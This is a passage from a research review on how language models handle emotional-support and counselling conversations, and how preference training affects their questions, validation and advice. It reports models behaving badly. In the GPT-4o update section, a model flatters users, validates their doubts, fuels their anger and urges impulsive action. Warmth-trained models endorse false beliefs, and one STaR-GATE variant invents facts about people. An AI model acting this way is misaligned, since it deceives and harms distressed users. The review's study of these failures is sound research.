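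A model in this test can therefore reflect on facts that someone else's questions brought out, but it may do worse when it has to find them itself. Jha and colleagues mention an earlier test in which GPT-4o, with a simpler prompt, talked for 45 minutes with actors playing patients. It averaged 2.5 on the technical score and 2.7 on the relational score, both below MITI's threshold for fair.

### Validating too soon

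Telling people that their feelings make sense can help them, but it requires knowing what those feelings are. Pang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *I Understand How You Feel* that models may validate feelings too early, too often or without enough evidence. They tested whether two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, could identify from a conversation in English or Japanese whether the next reply should validate the speaker's feelings.

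Pang and colleagues tested models' judgements about when validation is appropriate, so their figures don't measure how often the models validate people in their own replies. The dataset's labels, most of which came from a classifier, marked validation as right about 36% of the time. The published error rates imply that Llama chose it about 90% of the time and GPT-4.1 nano about 69%. On a smaller set of 200 messages, half of them labelled as needing validation, Llama chose it for 96% and GPT-4.1 nano for 45%. People who judged the same messages also chose it more often than the labels did, for about 67%. Llama plainly over-validates in these judgements, but the evidence that GPT-4.1 nano does is mixed.

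Clinicians have made similar complaints about actual replies. In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026), experts reviewed how chatbots handled ruptures, moments when the relationship between client and therapist is strained. The replies usually included the right elements, such as validation and next steps, but the chatbots moved to solutions too quickly and assumed the client's emotions instead of asking. One expert said the chatbot was "never getting to the root of their experience". Clinicians annotating conversations for *MindEval* (2025) noted that models asked few open questions, seldom checked their interpretations and narrowed the conversation too early. *The Art of Socratic Inquiry* (2026) likewise describes models that acknowledge passively and ask few, often generic, questions in cognitive behavioural therapy.

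These complaints are compatible with CAMI's constant questioning, because a chatbot can ask "How does that make you feel?" in every turn without ever checking whether it has understood the problem. With the person who can't sleep, it could test its guess about the cause by asking "Is it the work or the people?" A question about bedtime routines would leave a wrong guess uncorrected.

### How much an instruction changes

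Chiu and colleagues also tried to correct the models' habits by rewriting the prompt. One version included an instruction to ask more about the client's experiences.

| Model | Replies asking about experiences, original prompt | With the new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 29.9% | 57.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4% | 43.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 48.0% | 46.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.1% | 32.3% |

The gaps in the earlier comparison suggest that the average human counsellor asked such questions in about 44% of replies. Changing the prompt therefore moved GPT-4 from well below the human average to well above it. Another prompt, which discouraged problem-solving, cut GPT-4's rate of problem-solving from 47.6% to 26.5%, still above the human average of roughly 16%. The Llama models gave less advice when told to, but didn't ask more questions.

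The exercise coach used a more elaborate method, which had a larger effect. Before each reply, a separate step chose a motivational interviewing technique for the model to follow. In 160 test conversations, 98% of the coach's replies contained a question and 8% contained persuasion without permission. With the same general instructions but without the extra steps, 20% of GPT-4's replies contained a question and 43% contained persuasion without permission.

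A longer prompt doesn't necessarily change how newer models respond. When Baldo and colleagues listed their ten moves in the models' instructions, little changed. When they made the moves into tools and required the model to pick one before writing, all three models probed less, and the average distance from the human pattern roughly halved. The models still rarely taught patients a skill.

Because of these differences, results from a model carefully prompted to act as a counsellor are weak evidence of how a general chatbot responds when someone types about a bad month at work. Most people won't write an MI prompt first, and few would know how. The comparison by Scholich and colleagues and the replies in *Please Reach Out* are better evidence than the MITI benchmark of what these people will see, and both show a lot of advice. The benchmark is more useful to a company designing a counselling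 app, because it shows that models can hold back advice and reflect when the prompt is good enough.

### Explanations other than preference training

Chiu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback taught models to solve problems instead of asking about them. They attribute this to the training's short horizon and inexpert raters. Baldo and colleagues suggest that the same kind of training may be why models ask too many questions. Both could be right about the models they studied, since raters and instructions change over time. But if preference training can explain either result, neither is much evidence that preference training is the cause.

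The habits might come from human writing. In the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, tactics ranked in nearly the same order, from most to least common, for models as for the freelancers, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Models may have learned from ordinary text that supportive people paraphrase and give advice, and later training may only have made them do so more uniformly.

They might also come from the example answers that developers use before preference training. *DiaCBT* (2025) compared a standard model with three trained on counselling dialogues. The standard model asked 4.46 questions on average, and the others asked between 7.18 and 9.04. Some of the increase came from their conversations having more turns, but their questions also went deeper. Training a model to imitate different examples can evidently change how much it asks, even when no rater compares replies.

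Some of what models say may come from a developer's rules rather than from preference training. For example, a model that stops inviting conversation as suicide risk rises could be following a policy of sending people to a crisis line, even if raters would have preferred it to keep talking.

Comparing different companies' models doesn't isolate the effect of preference training either. GLM 5.2 probed less than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra when given the same therapist's instructions, but the three companies presumably trained their models with different texts, examples and raters. Following a single model through its training is more informative. Shaikh and colleagues did this for grounding acts, the clarifying questions and other moves people use to make sure they understand each other.

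## What happens when models are trained on preferences

In the experiment that tests the question most directly, two small models asked follow-up questions in emotional-support chats a fifth to a quarter less often after preference training. Other researchers have since changed what similar training methods reward, and got models to ask more or better questions. The drop therefore seems to come from the feedback developers usually collect, not from preference training itself.

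### One model, before and after

Shaikh and colleagues took their conversations from the support chats in ESConv. Their test has four steps:

1. They took 100 conversations and cut each one to 22 messages.
2. Wherever the supporter had written a message, they gave a model everything before it and had the model, playing the supporter, write its own version. The next test went back to the human supporter's words, so nobody ever answered the model's questions.
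3. GPT-4 labelled every message, human or generated, with at most one of three grounding acts.
4. They repeated this with copies of the model saved at different points in its training.

A follow-up question asks for more about what the person has said. For example, when someone wrote that their friends were upset about them leaving for a new job, the supporter asked, "Are you happy about the new position?" A clarification request checks the meaning of something already said. An acknowledgment only signals understanding, as in "I see" or "I understand".

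Shaikh and colleagues first trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to imitate example answers, saving ten copies along the way. They picked the copy whose timing best matched the human supporters'. They then ran DPO on it with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of preferred and rejected replies, and saved ten more copies. "Timing" in the table is Cohen's kappa, multiplied by 100, for agreement between the model and the human supporter on when to use an act. The human timing figures come from a separate exercise in which two people with counselling jobs wrote the next message for the same excerpts.

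| | People | Mistral before DPO | Mistral after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Acknowledgments | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% |
| Clarification requests | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Timing of follow-up questions | 36 | 18 | 15 |
| Timing of acknowledgments | 30 | 27 | 19 |
| Timing of clarification requests | 48 | 12 | 10 |

The paper concludes that preference training erodes grounding. For Mistral, that is true of timing and follow-up questions, but the three acts together rose from 32.6% of messages to 36.0%, because acknowledgments increased by more than questions fell. After DPO, the model's messages included more statements of understanding and fewer questions about the user's situation. This is close to the pattern that critics of preference training describe, although claiming to understand ("I see") without demonstrating it isn't quite sympathy.

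The fall in follow-up questions is not very certain on its own, since the margins of error (about 3 points either way) overlap. The trend in timing is stronger evidence. Over the ten copies saved during DPO, agreement with the human supporters declined steadily for all three acts, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89. It showed no trend during the imitation stage. But successive copies from a single training run resemble each other, so ten of them are much weaker evidence than ten separate runs. Some decline was also likely because DPO started from the best of the earlier copies, whose high score was probably partly due to luck. That luck would explain an initial drop better than a continuing decline.

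People also don't agree much about when to ask questions. Two counsellors had an agreement of 36 (kappa), so a model could ask at different moments from the original supporter and still choose sensible times.

### What the preference data rewarded

To find out why DPO had this effect, Shaikh and colleagues searched UltraFeedback for replies that contained a question. Questions appeared in 13.8% of preferred replies and 18.4% of rejected ones. The dataset is large enough that chance can't explain the gap. The search counted questions of every kind, so it doesn't show how often replies with good exploratory questions were preferred.

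A language model chose the better reply in each UltraFeedback pair, so the Mistral result shows what happens when a model is trained on another model's preferences rather than human ones.

The gap is big enough that training could have reduced follow-up questions much more than it did. Assuming the two replies in a pair ask questions independently of each other, the reply without a question wins about 58% of the time when only one asks. By the amplification formula, training at β = 0.1 would divide the odds of asking by about 30, and even training at β = 0.5 would halve them. In the experiment, the odds of a follow-up question fell only by a factor of 1.3. Real training stops well short of the formula's optimum. Most of UltraFeedback also consists of general requests, so Mistral may have learned to avoid questions mainly when answering those.

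Shaikh and colleagues also tested versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had trained on people's choices. The training data combined HH-RLHF, in which raters preferred direct advice to clarifying questions, with two other collections of human feedback. One version was trained with DPO and another with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model.

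| | Llama before preference training | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 15.2% | 11.2% | 12.1% |
| Acknowledgments | 16.7% | 16.1% | 14.1% |
| Clarification requests | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.6% |

Follow-up questions fell again, by 26% with DPO and 20% with PPO, and timing got worse for every act. This is the better evidence that ordinary human feedback discourages questions, because people supplied the preferences and two different training methods gave similar results. But acknowledgments didn't rise this time. "I understand" replaced questions only with the model-labelled data, so this may be specific to UltraFeedback or to Mistral.

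Neither experiment measured sympathy or advice. A message that said "I'm so sorry" and then recommended a fixed bedtime would not count as any of the three acts, so we can't tell from the results whether sympathy or advice replaced the missing questions. Shaikh and colleagues read 160 cases in which a person had used a grounding act and GPT-3.5 had not. The most common failure was a missing acknowledgment, and they describe the model as going straight to suggestions and solutions instead. That fits the view that advice is the main thing that replaces grounding acts, at least for GPT-3.5.

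### Asking for more questions in the prompt

GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 10.8% of its messages. Shaikh and colleagues tried to raise this rate by instructing the model to clarify ambiguities, follow up and acknowledge what people said, but to do so "carefully and like a trained therapist" and not overdo it.

The instruction made the model ask too many follow-up questions. They rose to 42.3% of its messages, about one and a half times the human supporters' rate. Shaikh and colleagues say that agreement with people barely improved, and conclude that prompting alone can't easily close the gap. That seems too harsh about follow-up questions, whose timing score rose from 12 to 26, the best of any model they tested on these chats. They are right about clarification requests, though: the model made only a few more, and their timing was no better than chance.

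### Later work on grounding

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) found that models still fail to initiate grounding with people and by default just follow the instructions they receive. This finding supports the existence of the gap more than any particular explanation of it. The paper suggests that developers could use its program for forecasting grounding needs as a reward model, so that preference training would help close the gap.

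*It Depends* (2025) is more informative about the cause, because it used DPO and got the opposite result. It studies ambiguous references, such as a pronoun that could refer to either of two things. The training data included 30 cases in which a user asked a plainly ambiguous question and the preferred reply addressed the ambiguity. On one test set, the trained model gave about as many correct replies as before but asked for clarification or hedged more often in all five languages tested. The paper considers this a drawback for the user. Either way, DPO evidently strengthens whatever distinguishes the preferred replies and does not inherently discourage questions.

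### The GPT-4o update

On a much larger scale, OpenAI used more feedback from ChatGPT users in an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It released the update in late April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

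OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says users sometimes favour more agreeable replies, so their feedback probably amplified the shift.

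OpenAI's tests before release had the same weakness as the training. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it on the strength of the evaluations and user test, a decision it later called wrong. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

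This is good evidence that rewarding a widely used chatbot for users' immediate reactions can push it towards agreement. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs data alone, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI published no comparison without the thumbs signal. The earlier version was also trained with reinforcement learning, so the episode is evidence about the mix of rewards rather than preference training as a whole.

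Neither statement mentions how often the model asked questions. A chatbot that agrees more readily could well ask fewer, since once it accepts "my partner wants me to fail," it has little reason to ask what the partner actually said. But a flattering chatbot could also ask many eager questions, as people do when they want to be liked. To find out, someone would have to compare the questions the model asked in conversations from before and after the update.

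### Training for warmth

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to imitate warmer versions of ordinary replies. The warmer models made more factual errors and endorsed more of their users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. This shows that training a model to sound caring can make its answers less accurate, though the experiment didn't use preference training or count the questions the models asked.

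Developers can also build the same bias into preference data. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) describes a medical chatbot trained on pairs in which a doctor's original reply is marked as rejected and a more soothing rewrite of it as preferred. DPO then rewards whatever the rewrites added. If they added comfort but never a question about symptoms, this training doesn't reward the chatbot for asking one.

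### Judging a question by the answer it makes possible

The two-turn example suggested that raters undervalue questions because they never see the reply that a question makes possible. Zhang, Knox and Choi tried the obvious remedy, which is to let them see it. They used factual queries that people can read in more than one way, and replaced human raters with simulated users:

1. For each query, a model writes six possible clarifying questions and one direct answer.
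2. Several simulated users, each with a different correct answer in mind, respond to every question.
3. The model uses each response to give a final answer. A question's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted, and the direct answer gets a score in the same way. If the two tie, the direct answer wins.
4. DPO trains the model on pairs of higher-scoring and lower-scoring replies.

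The researchers started with three small models already trained on examples of both asking and answering. The answer score in the table measures, out of 100, how well the final answers matched what the users wanted.

| Model | Queries it met with a question | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 12% → 56% | 21.3 → 24.3 |
| Llama 3 | 40% → 57% | 28.2 → 29.1 |
| Gemma | 43% → 61% | 20.3 → 24.6 |

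All three models asked more often, and their questions became more useful. The clearest evidence that the questions improved comes from versions that always asked. Training on the outcomes of questions raised their scores by about 5 to 7 points, which can't be explained by asking more often.

Training improved the timing of the model's questions only a little. Zhang and colleagues compared the trained Llama 2 with a procedure that asked equally often but at random. The model correctly identified whether a query was ambiguous 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for the random procedure. It did better at identifying when it could safely answer without asking (61.9% against 55.4%). A separate program trained only to decide whether to ask was better at identifying ambiguity (59.0%) but led to slightly worse answers. This may be because asking about some ambiguous queries doesn't help if the model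 can't use the reply.

Oddly, questions also helped with queries that had only one meaning, raising the score from 31.0 to 38.3 for the Llama 2 version that always asked. The simulated users knew the right answer. The researchers threw out any of these users' replies that contained it, but a reply can narrow the possibilities without naming the answer. Real users mostly ask because they don't know. Someone who writes "I don't know what's wrong with me" can describe the new manager, but can't hint at an answer they don't have.

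### Learning to use what the person says

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken et al., 2024) trained a model to ask about people's preferences before helping with everyday requests, such as recommending a book or suggesting ways to reduce negative thoughts. GPT-4 first wrote an ideal answer to each request for an invented person, using that person's life story. Mistral 7B, which didn't see the story, held ten short conversations with another model playing the person, and the researchers kept the one that made the ideal answer most probable. They then trained Mistral on its questions from that conversation and an answer it wrote afterwards.

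After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's for 72% of requests. That share fell to 65% or less when a different model played the person, so part of what Mistral learned was specific to one conversation partner.

Better questions account for only part of the trained model's gain, which came largely from learning to use what people told it. Andukuri and colleagues had the original model write answers from the trained model's conversations and compared them with answers it wrote from its own. The answers from the trained model's conversations won at most 57% of comparisons, and only 50% by the third round.

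Two variations went wrong. In one, the researchers trained Mistral on the questions but not on any answers. Its win rate fell with each round because it lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. In the other, they trained it on GPT-4's ideal answers, which contained details from the life story that had never come up in the conversation. Mistral learned to write as if it knew the person well without having found anything out, and it began to make up facts about people.

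*TO-GATE* (2025), which describes a later, similar method, reports a similar gap between the model's questions and its answers. The questions kept improving as training continued, but after a while the answers no longer improved consistently with them.

STaR-GATE doesn't show whether a model would ask questions at the right moments. The researchers fixed the length of each conversation in advance, so the model had to ask even when it didn't need to, and they didn't measure how often it would ask when given the choice.

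### Rewarding the whole conversation

In Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, the reward for a reply depends on the conversation that follows. During training, a simulated user carries on the conversation for a few turns after each possible reply, and a formula scores the result:

score = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity

Task success is, for example, whether a maths answer is right. The second term penalises conversations that make the user read and write a lot. λ sets how quickly this penalty grows, and the penalty is capped at 1. A language model judges interactivity. The reply's reward is the average score over the simulated continuations, so a question can get a high reward if the continuations after it score well.

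Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the untrained model and with the same model under instructions to ask follow-up and clarifying questions. These are the results for one of the trained versions, which used DPO and kept generating new conversations as it learned:

| | Untrained | Told to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the document the user wanted (0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
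| Coding problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity when writing documents (0–100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The instructed model sometimes asked for clarification it didn't need, much as GPT-3.5 did with Shaikh and colleagues' prompt. The trained model got better results with shorter conversations, so any questions it asked were probably worth the user's time. But the paper reports interactivity rather than a count of questions. Since interactivity is also part of the reward, its rise from 46 to 92 mostly confirms that the training worked as intended.

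To test whether looking ahead matters, Wu and colleagues also trained a version with the same components but scored each reply immediately. On document writing, the versions trained with look-ahead scoring did better on similarity, length and interactivity. This supports the idea that scoring replies immediately discourages useful questions.

Unlike most work on changed feedback, the CollabLLM study also tested its model with real users. When 201 crowdworkers wrote documents with an AI assistant, those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time. So a model can learn to ask questions that people appreciate, at least when they are working on a task.

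Applying this to emotional support would be difficult because the formula needs a measure of success, and a conversation with someone who can't sleep has no right answer as a maths problem does. Without that measure, a developer would reward only short, engaging conversations, which a chatbot could achieve by being pleasant. Lower distress a week later would be a better measure, but a simulated user can't supply it.

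*Grounded in Reality* (2025) instead rewarded the choice of question and the decision to stop separately. It used records of past conversations, judging what a model should have asked at each point by what came up later. For a small Qwen model, the share of questions judged good rose from 13% to 41%, and accuracy at deciding when to stop rose from 16% to 93%. Training explicitly on timing produced the largest improvement in timing among these studies. When the model only imitated the recorded conversations, it learned to stop (74%), but its questions got worse. DPO failed completely on a larger Qwen model. According to the paper, this is because a single label of "preferred" or "rejected" can't teach a model both what to ask and when to stop asking.

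### Changing what raters look for

Raters can also judge single replies by better criteria, which takes less work than simulating conversations. In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) worked with experts in social work and psychiatry to define seven principles for a good counselling reply. One is empathy. Another, encouraging self-exploration, calls for open-ended questions and reflective statements. For each of about 26,000 messages from people seeking help, four language models wrote replies, and GPT-4o scored each reply on every principle. The researchers averaged each reply's scores and built a dataset, PsychoCounsel-Preference, from pairs of replies whose averages differed by at least one point.

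Two psychotherapists checked 200 pairs; one agreed with GPT-4o's choice in 184 and the other in 170. Among general-purpose reward models, one picked the same reply as GPT-4o only 58% of the time, little better than the 50% expected by chance, while a much larger one did so 87% of the time. Some reward models that developers use for ordinary chat therefore give replies very little credit for following these principles.

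Zhang, Eack and Chen then trained Llama 3.1 8B in rounds. In each round, Llama wrote eight replies to a message, a reward model trained on the new dataset picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained Llama on that pair. Llama's win rate against GPT-4o, with GPT-4o as the judge, rose from 29% to 87%. When the replies had to be about as long as GPT-4o's, it rose from 19% to 77%. The psychotherapists also preferred the trained model.

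The published examples suggest that the model asks many questions, though nobody counted them. In reply to someone who gets anxious about decisions, it praises their courage, tells them their fear is normal, teaches a breathing-and-reflection exercise and asks ten questions, including "What does self-trust look like in action?" GPT-4o's reply contains four questions. Ten are too many to answer at once, and an MI coder would find many questions in the reply but few reflections. The better criteria encouraged questions but didn't teach the model when to ask them. Averaging scores over seven principles rewards a reply for doing a bit of everything, so the model learned to sympathise, ask and advise more, all in the same message.

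In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) surveyed 335 people who had had a mental health disorder in the past two years about what mattered to them. Empathy was ranked first by 63%, ahead of active listening, trust, autonomy and support for changing in their own way. But the ranking exaggerates the difference, because the importance ratings for the five criteria were nearly equal, between 4.2 and 4.4 out of 5.

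GPT-5 simulated 100 of the patients from their survey answers and ranked five replies to each of 2,379 Reddit posts on every criterion. The patients themselves never saw the replies. A patient who puts empathy first might want comfort or understanding, and GPT-5 decided which reply best fit that preference. Model judges tend to favour stock sympathy, so this step could easily have biased the data towards replies that sound caring.

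Beikzadeh and colleagues trained one version of Mistral 7B on the empathy rankings alone and another on empathy and safety together. GPT-5, now playing 50 different patients, compared the two versions' replies with those of several other models.

| Trained on | Comparisons won on empathy | Comparisons won on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy only | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Empathy and safety | 77.6% | 62.6% |

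Optimising for one criterion that patients value made the model worse on another that they need. The model could also ask fewer questions if raters looked only for empathy, but the study didn't count questions, so we can't tell whether this happened. The researchers trained another version on all five of the patients' criteria plus safety. When choosing comparisons for it, they noted that active listening overlapped substantially with the other criteria in the preference pairs. GPT-5 therefore had trouble distinguishing replies that showed active listening from replies that were good in other ways, which is unsurprising because each reply is a single message with no earlier conversation to listen to.

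Six clinicians then compared this last version with the original model on 100 posts. A majority preferred the trained model's reply in 64 cases, whereas GPT-5 had preferred it in nearly all. The clinicians agreed with one another about which reply was better overall barely more than would be expected by chance (kappa = 0.05).
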